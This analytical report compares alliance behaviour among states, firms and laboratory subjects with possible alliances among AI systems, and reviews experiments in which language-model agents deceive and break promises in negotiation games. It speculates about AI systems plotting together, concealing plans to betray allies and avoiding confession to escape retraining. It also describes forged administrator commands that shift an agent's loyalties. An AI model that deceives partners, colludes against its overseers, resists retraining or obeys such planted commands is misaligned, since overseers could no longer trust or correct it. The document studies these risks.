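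States rarely die, although Qin destroyed all its rivals in ancient China. A state that betrays an ally therefore usually has to live with the victim afterwards. Bulgaria lost to Serbia in 1913 but invaded it two years later, with Germany and Austria-Hungary on its side. An AI system that could destroy its partner would not have to fear such revenge, so betrayal would probably be more common among such systems than it has been among states.

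Regulators complicate the comparison with firms by rewarding defection. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe offer immunity from fines to the first cartel member that confesses, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others do. Humans could make a similar offer to AI systems that reveal a plot, though any cartel that survives such offers is evidence that the method can fail. The offer works on firms largely because they trust the authorities to honour it. An AI system that expects its developers to retrain it after it confesses has much less reason to do so.

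The people who run states and firms also change. A new government may abandon its predecessor's allies, and a new manager may not share the old one's friendships or fear of prison. An AI system with a fixed goal could be a steadier partner. But if developers replace it every few months, its allies face something like a change of government with each new version, far more often than treaty partners usually do.

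Cheating could be easier or harder to detect among AI systems than among cartel members. Software can watch prices constantly, and AI allies might monitor each other far more closely than cartel members can, but they might also be better at hiding what they do. The problems of shifting power, new entrants and dividing gains depend little on human psychology, so these parts of the record are the most likely to apply to AI systems.

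## Many great powers compared with two or one

Treaty records show how often allies keep their promises, but not whether a world of many powers is peaceful or how long it lasts. Political scientists have debated both questions since 1964, when Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that the world is safer with many great powers and Waltz argued that it is safer with two. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, others made a case for one great power.

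Specialists call each great power a pole, so a world with one is unipolar and a world with two is bipolar.

### How the number of powers could affect the risk of war

In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer argued that a government has limited attention to give its rivals. When there are two great powers, each can concentrate on the other, but when there are five, a power that watches all its rivals equally gives each a quarter of its attention. Deutsch and Singer thought a government must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two drift into war, so adding powers can prevent war by keeping each rival's share below that minimum. States that quarrel over one matter may also need each other's help with another.

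But five powers form ten pairs that could go to war, while two powers form only one. If each pair's chance of war fell in proportion to attention, a world with five powers would have 2.5 times as many wars as a world with two. If it fell with the square of attention, because both sides have to be looking for a fight, the five-power world would have about 0.6 times as many. So the argument works only if the chance of war falls much faster than attention does.

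Waltz thought two powers were safe because each concentrated its attention on the other. Each knows where the danger lies, notices the other's gains and responds at once, mostly by building up its own strength, and neither depends much on allies. The United States lost China as an ally in 1949 and the Soviet Union lost it about a decade later, yet the superpowers' rivalry continued much as before. With several great powers, a government has to guess who will side with whom, and a wrong guess can start a war.

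Both sides of this debate accept that more powers create more uncertainty, but they disagree about whether uncertainty makes leaders cautious or makes them blunder. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued that the number of poles is only weakly correlated with conflict, and that much depends on leaders' attitudes to risk. This dependence makes the debate hard to apply to AI systems, whose attitudes to risk would come from training and might vary between developers.

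John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), agrees with Waltz that two powers are safest, but thinks inequality matters as well as number. He considers unbalanced multipolarity the most dangerous arrangement, in which one of several great powers is strong enough to try to dominate the rest. That power has a real chance of success, and its neighbours know it. Roughly equal powers have little to gain from trying. Mearsheimer's view is nearly the opposite of Wagner's theoretical result that the more stable of the peaceful distributions are unequal.

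William Wohlforth defended unipolarity in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that no state could hope to beat the United States in a war or a long rivalry, so none would compete with it for leadership. The United States could also settle quarrels among other major states, because everyone would know which side would win once it intervened. Weaker states would lose less by siding with the leader than by opposing it.

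Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but he expects other kinds of war. During the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could look to the other for protection. In a unipolar world it has no such protector, so it may build up its own forces, and the dominant power may attack to stop it. If the dominant power instead withdraws from the world's disputes, the other major states may fight among themselves. Monteiro adds that a state is not necessarily content with what it has just because it is the only great power.

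He also distinguishes a unipolar world from an empire, in which one state controls the foreign policy of all the others. His theory does not cover empires. By his count, eight other nuclear-armed states could deter an attack by the United States, and many weaker states could still pursue policies it disliked. The American record since 1990 is therefore weak evidence about a single dominant AI system, which might be able to disarm its rivals as well as outmatch them.

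### What the counts of wars show

Monteiro uses the Correlates of War dataset, a standard list of wars since 1816. His basic unit is the great-power year, so a calendar year with six great powers counts as six. The last row of the table divides his number of wars by calendar years instead.

| | Many powers, 1816–1945 | Two powers, 1946–1989 | One power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States counted as great powers | Eight, though not all for the whole period | United States and Soviet Union | United States |
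| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars between states that involved a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Unipolarity is by far the worst by Monteiro's measure, but multipolarity is the worst by calendar years because it had more great powers to start or join wars. Monteiro's measure is better for estimating how often a given great power will be at war, and the calendar measure is better for estimating how often at least one will be. Bipolarity is best on both, though only slightly better than multipolarity on Monteiro's.

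None of these figures measures how destructive the wars were, and the multipolar column includes both world wars. Monteiro mentions the view that wars since the Cold War have killed fewer people, but thinks it is hard to tell how much the number of great powers contributed to this.

Mearsheimer counted only wars fought in Europe from 1792 to 1990. A great power was at war there in about 80% of the 44 years he classed as unbalanced multipolarity, 18% of the 109 years of balanced multipolarity, and 2% of the 46 years of bipolarity. The Cold War looks almost free of war in his count largely because he left out the wars in Korea and Vietnam, which were outside Europe.

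These figures cover many years but far fewer independent cases. Mearsheimer's 44 unbalanced years come from three attempts at domination, one French and two German. Monteiro's bipolar and unipolar columns each describe a single case, and the United States appears in both. The war in Afghanistan was under way in eleven of the thirteen unipolar years at war. Nuclear weapons arrived just as multipolarity ended, so they could explain the long peace between the superpowers at least as well as the number of poles.

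Researchers still disagree about how many great powers there were in a given year. H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly review forum, notes that in 1993 Waltz still described the world as bipolar "in an altered state" and expected Germany and Japan to become great powers. On his view, the 1991 war over Kuwait would count as a war under bipolarity rather than unipolarity. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in 2023 that the United States was still the only pole, while Randall Schweller, in a 2026 book, describes a world of two unequal poles.

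The meaning of "stability" has also changed. Monteiro traces how Waltz included peace in his definition in 1964, dropped it in 1979 and later called the original definition a mistake. Wohlforth included peace again in 1999, and Monteiro avoids the word "stability". Deutsch and Singer's definition required that no nation become dominant, so a unipolar world is unstable by their standard, however peaceful it is. If stability means only durability, the multipolar period in the table was more stable than the bipolar one, since it lasted almost three times as long and had begun well before 1816.

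Monteiro did not try to rank the three arrangements, and he thinks the unipolar era is too short for a proper test. Stuenkel (2014), reviewing his later book, objects that it leaves unclear whether unipolarity is better or worse than the alternatives. If the aim is to avoid wars between great powers, the counts support a modest preference for two powers over many, but they are much too limited to establish a law.

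### Being dragged into a war or leaving it to others

Multipolarity is supposed to be dangerous because alliances can fail in two opposite ways. The first is chain-ganging, in which a state is dragged into an ally's war because the ally is too important to lose. The name comes from prisoners chained together, who must all follow if one moves. In 1914, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly because losing its closest ally would have left it alone between France and Russia. Russia backed Serbia and France backed Russia, so a quarrel in the Balkans became a war among nearly all the great powers.

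Buck-passing means leaving others to resist a common threat. Suppose a rising power threatens three states, and any two of them can stop it. Each state values its independence at 10 and loses 3 by resisting. If the other two resist, a state gets 7 by helping and 10 by staying out. Each would like to be the one that stays out, but if all three do, each loses its independence and gets 0. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that others would bear most of the burden of stopping Germany.

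In a 1990 article, Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder attributed the difference between the two failures to what leaders believed about war. In 1914 most thought attackers had the advantage, so an ally might fall within weeks unless its partners joined in immediately. In the 1930s many thought defenders had the advantage, so they could let others do the early fighting. AI systems that could disable each other within hours would have even less time to wait than governments had in 1914.

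Chain-ganging mainly threatens peace, while buck-passing threatens the survival of a multipolar world. If allies were more reliable, buck-passing would be rarer but chain-ganging more likely, so no level of reliability removes both dangers.

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that when one of three great powers suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it. The paper examines three such systems, one in the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two in China, in the third and sixth centuries AD. Both Chinese systems ended with a single state ruling everything, which fits poorly with Wagner's theoretical claim that three is the most stable number of powers.

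### How often balancing has failed

Waltz believed that when one state threatens to dominate, others will ally or arm themselves against it, and that this had held in every century anyone could study. Most of the evidence came from modern Europe, which had also inspired the theory.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, studied eight cases, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, a book from the same project, explain that they tested whether states usually resisted a potential dominant power and whether power usually stayed divided. They did not count joining the strongest state against a local enemy as balancing, because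 it helped that state grow.

In these cases one state usually came to dominate. Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. Resistance benefits even the states that don't contribute, so each is tempted to contribute too little. Governments are often unsure which rival is the real threat, and stopping one can clear the way for another. A state may also prefer a strong but distant partner to a weaker neighbour it fears more. An ambitious power can make these problems worse by paying some opponents to stand aside.

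The result shows that balancing doesn't always prevent domination, but it doesn't give a reliable failure rate. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin are famous because they conquered their neighbours, so they are not a random sample, and two of the eight case studies concern Rome. The researchers also counted a system as dominated if one state controlled most of it, even loosely. That includes Ming China's leadership of Korea and Vietnam, which remained separate states.

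Multipolarity sometimes survived because new powers joined the system. Russia and the United States entered Europe's contests from the edges and helped stop states at the centre from taking over. New developers might similarly help stop the leading AI powers from taking over, if those leaders left them room to grow.

### Qin and the six other states

China had a multipolar system for centuries before Qin conquered it. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, which compares ancient China with early modern Europe, dates this system from 656 BC, when a group of states led by Qi checked Chu's expansion. Over the next three centuries, several other states tried to dominate and failed. Wei was the last of these before Qin's rise, and Qi defeated it twice when it attacked its neighbours. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* asks why the states could balance against Wei and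 Qi but not Qin.

Qin started as one of the weaker great powers. In 356 BC it began to reorganise its government so that officials could reach every household. It gave land to registered men, taxed most of what they produced beyond their basic needs and conscripted them. Soldiers could earn land and honours for victories, and faced torture or death for desertion. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC, and it won 47 of those 51.

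Six other large states could have opposed Qin: Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao. Diplomats called an alliance of the weaker states against the strongest *hezong*. But the other states responded to Qin's 51 wars with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the other three won but did not permanently stop its rise. The six also kept seizing land from each other, and fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars. Zhang Yi, a diplomat who advised Qin's king, thought *hezong* was hopeless because "even blood brothers fight over money".

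Qin responded with *lianheng*, a strategy of dividing its opponents and dealing with them one at a time through bribes, separate agreements and fraud.

| Date (BC) | Qin's problem | What Qin did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Wei had a formidable army | Invited Wei's commander to peace talks and captured him | Qin took land with little fighting |
| 312 | Chu and Qi, both stronger than Qin, were allies | Offered Chu 600 *li* of land to leave Qi, then handed over 6 | Chu attacked in anger and lost, while Qi looked on |
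| 279 | Zhao might attack while Qin invaded Chu | Made peace with Zhao | Qin took the western half of Chu |
| 260 | Zhao had held out for two years | Bribed officials to have Zhao's commander dismissed | Zhao suffered a crushing defeat |
| 247 | An alliance under a Wei general had beaten Qin | Paid for rumours that he wanted the throne | Wei's king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved |

For much of this time Qin was not obviously the main threat. Qi was stronger until 288 BC, and in 284 an alliance that Qin had encouraged crushed Qi. Qin was then clearly the main threat, but most of its potential opponents were already badly weakened. By 257 Qin held about half the territory in the system. Formal balance-of-power models predict that the other states will unite before any state passes half, but they assume that everyone can tell when a state is approaching that point. Qin took land piece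 by piece and killed defeated soldiers in large numbers, so its victims could not rebuild.

Even then the outcome was open. The alliance of 247 BC, the only one with a single commander, drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after that alliance broke up. In 236 Qin switched to rapid conquest, still paying bribes to prevent a last-minute coalition. The other six states each fought alone. Han fell in 230, followed by Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and finally Qi in 221 BC.

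Qin's domination did not bring lasting peace. The new emperor kept trying to expand the empire, and the burden of taxes, forced labour and military service helped provoke widespread rebellions. His dynasty collapsed in 206 BC. The six states regained their independence only briefly, because the Han dynasty used Qin's administrative system to rebuild the empire, and power was soon concentrated again under a new ruling family.

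### Why Europe stayed divided

Hui argues that Europe's powers survived more because the strongest of them were bad at conquest than because they balanced well. From the 1490s, France and the Habsburgs used mercenaries, whom they often could not pay. They raised money by borrowing and selling public offices, which funded the next campaign but reduced later revenue. Both were constantly close to bankruptcy. Their wars usually left borders near where they had started, and large states rarely had to fight for survival.

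European rulers also relied heavily on allies. A ruler who might need an enemy as an ally the next year had good reason not to massacre its army. Qin had its own resources, so it had no such reason. Dependence on allies therefore restrained European conquerors, even though the alliances kept changing.

Revolutionary France came closest to repeating Qin's success. It introduced universal conscription, reformed its taxes and promoted able officers, among them Napoleon, who was good at isolating his enemies. Hui describes France in 1810 as on the verge of uniting Europe under one ruler, as Qin had united China. But France's reforms were so sudden that they alarmed other states, while Qin's had looked like improvements on what its neighbours were already doing. France also relied on allies, who supplied about half of the 600,000 troops Napoleon led against Russia in 1812. Qin raised an army of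 the same size against Chu entirely from its own people, although France probably had more inhabitants than all the Warring States together. Britain had much better credit than France and could borrow to pay France's allies to change sides.

Other writers explain the difference by geography, weapons or culture. Hui replies that China also had mountain ranges and great rivers, that ancient weapons hardly made conquest easier than artillery did, and that Europe's states also shared a common civilisation. Her replies are reasonable, but two cases that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference decided the outcome. She does not claim that they can, and she stresses that either system might have ended differently.

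The contrast is also smaller than it looks. China's multipolar system lasted 435 years by Hui's dates, and Europe's lasted 450 years if it began in 1495 and ended in 1945, as Monteiro's classification implies. Both systems lasted far longer than most of the alliances within them, and both eventually ended.

Conquest strengthened the victor more in China than in Napoleon's Europe, partly because a victor in China could use what it took. Qin's rivals had orderly administrations, so Qin could turn a defeated state into new prefectures and counties. Napoleon found much less administration to take over, and in Spain he faced a guerrilla war. Capturing computing power would probably be closer to the Chinese case. A victorious AI system could run copies of itself on a rival's undamaged machines, with no resentful population to govern, so each conquest might quickly make the next one easier.

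## Laboratory experiments with people in alliances

In small laboratory experiments, economists can test how a fairer agreement changes an alliance, and how hard former allies fight each other compared with players who were never allied. Nobody can rerun the Balkan War to test either for Serbia and Bulgaria. Economists also set the payoffs, so they know what each player stands to gain from loyalty or betrayal. They can assign allies at random, which removes the problem that states choose partners they already trust.

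### Fighting over a prize won together

Economists ran a series of alliance experiments with students at the University of Munich. In the basic game, A and B are allies against C, and the prize is 450 tokens. Each player chooses how many tokens to spend on the contest and gets none of them back. A side's chance of winning equals its share of all the tokens spent, so if A and B spend 40 each and C spends 80, the allies have an even chance.

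In *Brothers in arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) had some pairs of victorious allies split the prize equally and others compete against each other for all of it in a second contest. For comparison, pairs of strangers played only the second contest.

In theory, the coming fight between the allies should weaken the alliance. Two players who care only about money would each spend 112.5 tokens on the second contest, together wasting half the prize. Beating C is then worth 112.5 tokens to each ally instead of 225, so they have less reason to spend on it. The allies' predicted joint spending against C falls from 50 tokens to 18, while C's predicted spending falls from 100 to 72. The allies' chance of winning drops from a third to a fifth.

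Ke and colleagues reported that allies foresaw having to fight each other and put less effort into defeating C, their shared opponent. They also reported that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. A 2010 working paper on the same experiment had found no significant difference on either point, but only 24 of its 240 students played as strangers, so its comparison of former allies with strangers was weak. The published results are the better guide, though they deserve less confidence because the findings changed between versions.

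Neither version provides evidence that having been allies makes people compete less hard against each other afterwards. In a questionnaire for the working paper, 38% of former allies said they had held back in the second contest to save both players money, compared with 17% of strangers. But the two groups spent about the same on average.

### When allies can choose peace

Those allies had no choice about whether to fight. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, gave 282 students that choice. After a victory, each ally voted to split the prize or to fight for all of it. If the votes differed, the fight went ahead nine times out of ten. Subjects played 24 rounds with changing partners.

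In every version of the game, each ally could expect more from splitting the prize peacefully than from fighting over it. An equal split gave each ally 225 tokens, while the theoretical prediction for a fight was 112.5. In one version, a random draw after the victory assigned 70% of the prize to one ally and 30% to the other if they split it peacefully. Even the smaller share was worth 135 tokens, so players who cared only about money would never have fought.

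| Version | Allies who voted to fight | Victorious alliances that fought | Rounds the alliance won against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 13.6% | 24.0% | 48% |
| 70:30 split | 32.6% | 54.5% | 42% |
| Equal split, with secret statements of intent | 16.8% | 27.5% | 49% |
| Equal split, with public statements of intent | 14.4% | 25.4% | 46% |

Most alliances with an equal split stayed peaceful, which is evidence against the view that allies inevitably turn on each other after a victory. A quarter of them fought, although both members would have been richer if they had not. With the unequal split, more than half fought. Allies offered the smaller share were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for a fight than allies offered an equal share.

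The fights were also wasteful. Former allies spent an average of 165 tokens each, which left them with an average of 60 from a prize that could have given them 225 each. An ally who refused the smaller share gave up a certain 135 tokens for a fight that left allies with 60 on average.

Allies also put less effort into fighting the common enemy when the prize would be split unequally. They each spent about 17 fewer tokens than allies with an equal split, and they won fewer rounds. The unequal split itself gave them no reason to try less hard, because they did not know who would get the larger share until C had lost, and each could expect half the prize on average. Ke and colleagues attribute the lower effort to the allies' correct expectation that they would fight each other more. An alliance can therefore be weaker long before anyone leaves it.

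One member was usually enough to start a fight, so fights might be more likely in larger alliances. If each of seven allies independently had a 13.6% chance of choosing to fight, and any one of them could start a fight, the chance of one would be about 64%.

Allies were also more likely to vote for a fight when they had spent more against C than their partner had, by about 10 percentage points for a gap of 100 tokens. Serbia complained of a similar imbalance with Bulgaria in 1913.

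### Promises that cost nothing

In the last two versions in the table, each ally had to state before the contest with C whether they intended to split or fight, though the statement was not binding. When partners could see the statements, 89% of players promised to split, but their alliances broke up about as often as those that had made no promises.

Secret statements were more honest. Only 81% of players said they intended to split when nobody else would see their statement. Among players who did not do what they had said, 69% of those who had made public promises switched from peace to fighting, compared with 40% of those whose statements were secret. Some players evidently promised peace publicly to keep their partner's help.

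When one ally publicly announced that it would fight, its partner spent about 31 tokens less against C, so an ally that planned to fight had a reason to hide it. An AI system that planned to turn on its allies would have the same reason to hide its plan, and its allies would have little reason to trust a promise that required no sacrifice to make.

These statements were a single choice between two options, so the result doesn't show that conversation is useless. But free conversation brings in other influences. *The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2015) reports that talkative and aggressive subjects did better than others in early face-to-face bargaining experiments. Most later experiments, including the paper's own, therefore keep players anonymous and limit what they can communicate.

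### Who wants to join

Random assignment leaves out the decision to form an alliance. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) had 231 subjects play the same kind of three-player contest. In half the rounds, A and B voted on whether to ally against C or have all three compete separately, and a random draw settled any disagreement. In the other half, the computer decided whether A and B were allied.

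In theory, A and B together earn the same whether or not they form an alliance. To give the vote a consequence, the researchers added a fee of 5 tokens to one of the options. An alliance received 63% of votes when the fee was for standing alone and 49% when it was for allying.

Players who spent heavily when competing alone were less likely to vote for an alliance. Herbst and colleagues explain that weakly motivated players gain by joining a strong partner and letting it do most of the spending, so strong players prefer to stay out. The strongest AI systems might avoid alliances for the same reason, unless they needed help to win.

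Alliances that players had chosen spent more on the contest than alliances that the computer had imposed. They won only slightly more often, in 48.2% of contests compared with 47.3%, because their opponent, C, also spent more against them. As a result, their members earned less than members of imposed alliances.

### Bargaining when any two can exclude the third

All these contests paired the same two players against the third, so nobody could lure an ally away. Tremewan and Vanberg tested the majority game, in which any two players can take the whole prize and the core is empty. Their 72 subjects bargained in groups of three over 12 points per second. Each player selected a division on a screen, and whenever at least two players had selected the same one, the points were split that way. Players could switch at any time. A game ended after 30 seconds of agreement, and subjects played 20 games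 with changing partners.

By the last ten games, pairs that excluded the third player accounted for about two-thirds of the time.

| Division of the 12 points | Share of time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 each for all three | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| 6 each for two players | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Uneven, between two players | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Uneven, among all three | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

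These averages imply about fifteen successive agreements in a game lasting half a minute. When two players were sharing equally, there was roughly a 28% chance each second that one of them would leave for the excluded player. In about half of these moves, the player who switched got more than the 6 points they already had. When a pair was dividing the points unevenly, the most common change was for the excluded player to team up with the one getting less, though this made up only 38% of moves to a different kind of division.

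Alliances changed quickly, as the theory permits. Players mostly pursued immediate gain, since 87% of proposals and 78% of acceptances gave the player who made them at least as many points as before. Equal pairs were common but lasted hardly longer than unequal ones, and no longer in later games than in earlier ones. The theory of stable sets suggested that equal pairs might last because a player tempted by a better offer would fear being abandoned next, but these players showed little such restraint.

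Restraint would seldom have earned them more anyway. Tremewan and Vanberg estimated how often each kind of division led to each other kind, then calculated a player's expected earnings over time from every two-way split. Taking more now almost always meant earning more later as well. The one exception was that a player with 11 of the 12 points would have done slightly better with 10.

The equal three-way split was the most durable agreement, although any two players could have increased their shares by leaving it. It had an 86% chance of lasting from one second to the next. With experience, players excluded somebody more often, but equal splits also lasted longer, averaging 3.7 seconds in the first ten games and 6.3 in the last ten. Groups spent about a fifth of their time in equal splits throughout.

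Switching allies was unusually easy in this experiment, because the clock stopped and nobody lost any points when no two players agreed. Allies who had to move data centres, or who risked attack while changing sides, would probably switch much less often. The games were also too short to show whether the turnover would have continued forever.

In another experiment, Tremewan and Vanberg had three players settle on a single division that they couldn't change later. Most games ended with two players excluding the third, so the preference for pairs doesn't depend on being able to switch partners.

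### What made people more loyal

Some subjects in the first bargaining experiment rewarded loyalty. In the early games, each time a player's partner turned down a tempting offer, the player became about 6 percentage points less likely to accept an offer from the outsider. The effect disappeared as subjects gained experience.

The origin of the prize also seems to affect whether people exclude others from it. Merkel and Vanberg (2019), in *Legislative bargaining with joint production*, had groups of three produce the money together before dividing it. Few people then tried to pair up and exclude the third member, even when a majority could decide. Proposed divisions generally fell between equal shares and shares proportional to what each person had produced.

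This result may be consistent with the Munich experiments, in which winning together created no goodwill. People in both may have believed that those who contribute more deserve a larger share. Merkel and Vanberg's subjects could propose a division that recognised a partner's larger contribution. The Munich allies could only accept a fixed split or fight, so an ally who had done most of the work had no peaceful way to claim more.

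Shared identity can determine who gets left out of a coalition. In *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, two of the three players belonged to one group and the third to another, and the third player earned significantly less. The two may have cared more about each other, or they may have used their shared membership as an obvious way to choose a partner. AI systems made by the same developer could pair up for the second reason even if they didn't care about each other.

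None of these experiments tests long partnerships, because the researchers changed players' partners between rounds. Repetition may not help if one player can eliminate the other. Ke and colleagues describe an experiment by McBride and Skaperdas in which defeating an opponent ended all future conflict with it. Players were more likely to fight when the future mattered more, as the attack-or-wait model predicts when a first strike can destroy its victim.

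### Small stakes and human feelings

The Munich prize was worth 10 euros, and the subjects were students with an average age of about 23. An ally who refused the 30% share gave up 75 tokens on average, or 1.67 euros. Only 6 of the 24 rounds counted toward payment, so the expected cost of refusing was about 42 cents. People might be more willing to accept an unfair offer if refusing it could ruin them. In the 2010 working paper, doubling the prize roughly doubled what players spent, but that is weak evidence of how people would behave with stakes thousands of times larger.

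The subjects in these games could not launch a surprise attack, hide their strength or permanently destroy a partner. The allies in the contests could turn on each other only after C had lost, and then they fought on equal terms. The argument that alliances would break down rapidly relies heavily on the chance to strike first, which no subject had.

Human feelings made people less cooperative in one kind of game and more cooperative in the other. Subjects in the Munich contests had a financial incentive to keep the peace, so they fought for some other reason, perhaps resentment, enjoyment of winning or a wish not to end up behind a partner. In the majority game, the financial incentive was to exclude somebody, but feelings helped to keep all three players in. Subjects who scored higher on agreeableness in a personality test chose the equal three-way split more often. AI systems that cared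 only about their own gains might therefore fight less than people do when fighting would waste the prize, and exclude a third party more often when they would lose nothing by it.

Some of this behaviour doesn't require human feelings. Subjects who disliked risk also chose the three-way split more often, which made sense because it guaranteed the 4 points per second that players averaged anyway. A cautious AI system could make the same choice without any sense of fairness. The wish to stay ahead of a partner might also arise in AI systems. Ke and colleagues point out that evolution can favour players who fight over a small share, even at a loss, because success depends on doing better than others. Training that rewards a system for beating its competitors could have a similar effect.

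## Experiments with language-model agents in alliances

Researchers have tested language-model agents in games like those used in laboratory studies of people. Players talk privately, nobody enforces their promises, and only one player can win the prize. The results are easy to misread because an agent may break a promise for several reasons. The rules of the game may reward it, or the prompt (the agent's written instructions) may encourage it. The agent may lose track of the game and fail to do what it intended. Its training may also have given it a tendency to break promises in almost any setting. That tendency would persist in a real alliance, while the other causes could be absent in a different game.

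### How often agents keep their agreements

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,100 games of simplified Risk, a board game of conquest. Four players compete for 12 territories, ten of which form four regions. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to succeed wins. There are only two such pairs, so any two players want either the same regions or completely different ones. Players with different targets are natural allies until one of them is close to winning.

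On each turn, a player can start one private conversation and can help another player by placing up to two troops on that player's territory. Players see only the territories they hold or border, and no rule enforces a deal. In one game, Yellow hid its goal from Blue, allied with both Blue and Green, and then talked Blue into attacking Green. Blue later turned on Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its help again and won on turn 17 by betraying Blue.

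The follow-through rate is the share of agreements that a player carries out. A language model picked out the agreements in each conversation, and a program checked them against the player's later moves. Forty students and faculty members from one university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. Agents played from the same starting positions.

| Player | Games won | Follow-through rate | Negotiations involving deception |
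|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 65.4% | Not measured |
| Agents using a mix of six models | 22.0% | 70.2% | 20.2% |
| Agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 77.7% | 31.2% |

People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the agents kept 70.2%. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.43), so a gap at least this large would be quite common even if the two groups were equally reliable. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro kept significantly more of its agreements than people did. O'Neill and colleagues nevertheless describe people in their abstract as significantly less reliable partners than the agents. The people also dealt only with AI opponents, so their rate may not show how they would treat each other.

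Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its partners more often than the other agents did, but it also kept more of its agreements. A player can do both by hiding its goal from an ally while doing everything it promised. An ally's record of keeping agreements is therefore weak evidence that it is honest about its plans.

Agents looked much less reliable in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over pre-World War I Europe. Players exchange messages, then all submit their orders at once. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. The share of promises they broke ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2, and it depended heavily on the kind of promise.

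| Model | Promises not to attack | Promises to stay neutral | Promises to join an attack | Promises to support a partner's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% broken | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Nearly half of Kimi K2's promises were to join an attack, compared with about 5% of Mistral Small's. If every model had made the four kinds of promise equally often, Kimi K2 would have broken 53% of them, Mistral Small 52%, Qwen3 49% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would still be the most reliable, but the other three would be hard to tell apart, especially with only eight games each.

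The measurements are rough. One copy of the model GPT-4o picked out the clearest promise in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept it. When Duffy and colleagues had three such judges rate 50 messages, the judges agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.5. The judge could also have counted help that arrived a turn late as a broken promise.

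### Errors that look like betrayal

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models broke promises to attack or give support most often because those promises limited their freedom most. A less flattering explanation is that the models often failed to act, which the judges counted as breaking a promise. A power can keep a promise of peace by doing nothing, but not a promise to attack. A model that ordered all its units to stay in place would therefore appear very loyal in the first two columns of the table and treacherous in the last two.

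These models often kept their units in place. Before the researchers improved the prompts, 58.9% of Mistral Small's orders were to hold position. The game also rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, and a unit held its position if the model failed to correct a rejected order.

Promises not to attack are a better test of betrayal, because a model usually has to act to break one. The models broke these promises between 19% and 49% of the time. Some of these cases could have been mistakes, but few could have resulted from inaction.

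A forged instruction can also change an agent's loyalties. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and gave a model playing Turkey a single phase of the game to win them over. Lies worked in 11% of attempts, while fake commands written to look as if they came from an administrator worked in 31%. An attempt counted as a success if the target's view of Turkey improved at all from "enemy". All the targets were Mistral Small, so better models might resist such commands. But if agents in an alliance did obey them, the alliance could lose a member whose goals had not changed and that had received no better offer.

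Agents can still make flawed agreements when software enforces them automatically. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that negotiate tariffs and market shares, and its software applies whatever valid terms two countries sign. An agent with a simple step-by-step prompt reached agreement 75% of the time but finished with an economic score of 57.1, compared with 68.8 for an agent that learned from the results of earlier deals. Some deals contained terms that the software could not apply, and others promised more goods than the exporter could produce.

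In the trade game, two partners can also harm a third without breaking any promise. If a country grants one supplier 30% of its market, its other suppliers share the remaining 70%, so two suppliers that had 60% and 40% would be left with 42% and 28%.

### Promises that the agents did not choose

The highest overall rate of promise-breaking comes from an experiment in which the agents didn't choose their promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six single-round games. They gave an agent a public announcement to make, told it what the other players had announced, and asked what it would do. On average, agents departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 29% to 68%.

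Most of this follows from the researchers assigning announcements that covered every possible action, including foolish ones. In one game, each player has 5 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and the players divide it equally. With three players, each token contributed returns only half a token to its contributor, so a player always ends up with more tokens by contributing nothing. An agent that always contributes nothing will depart from five of the six possible announcements, or 83%. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in exactly 83% of cases.

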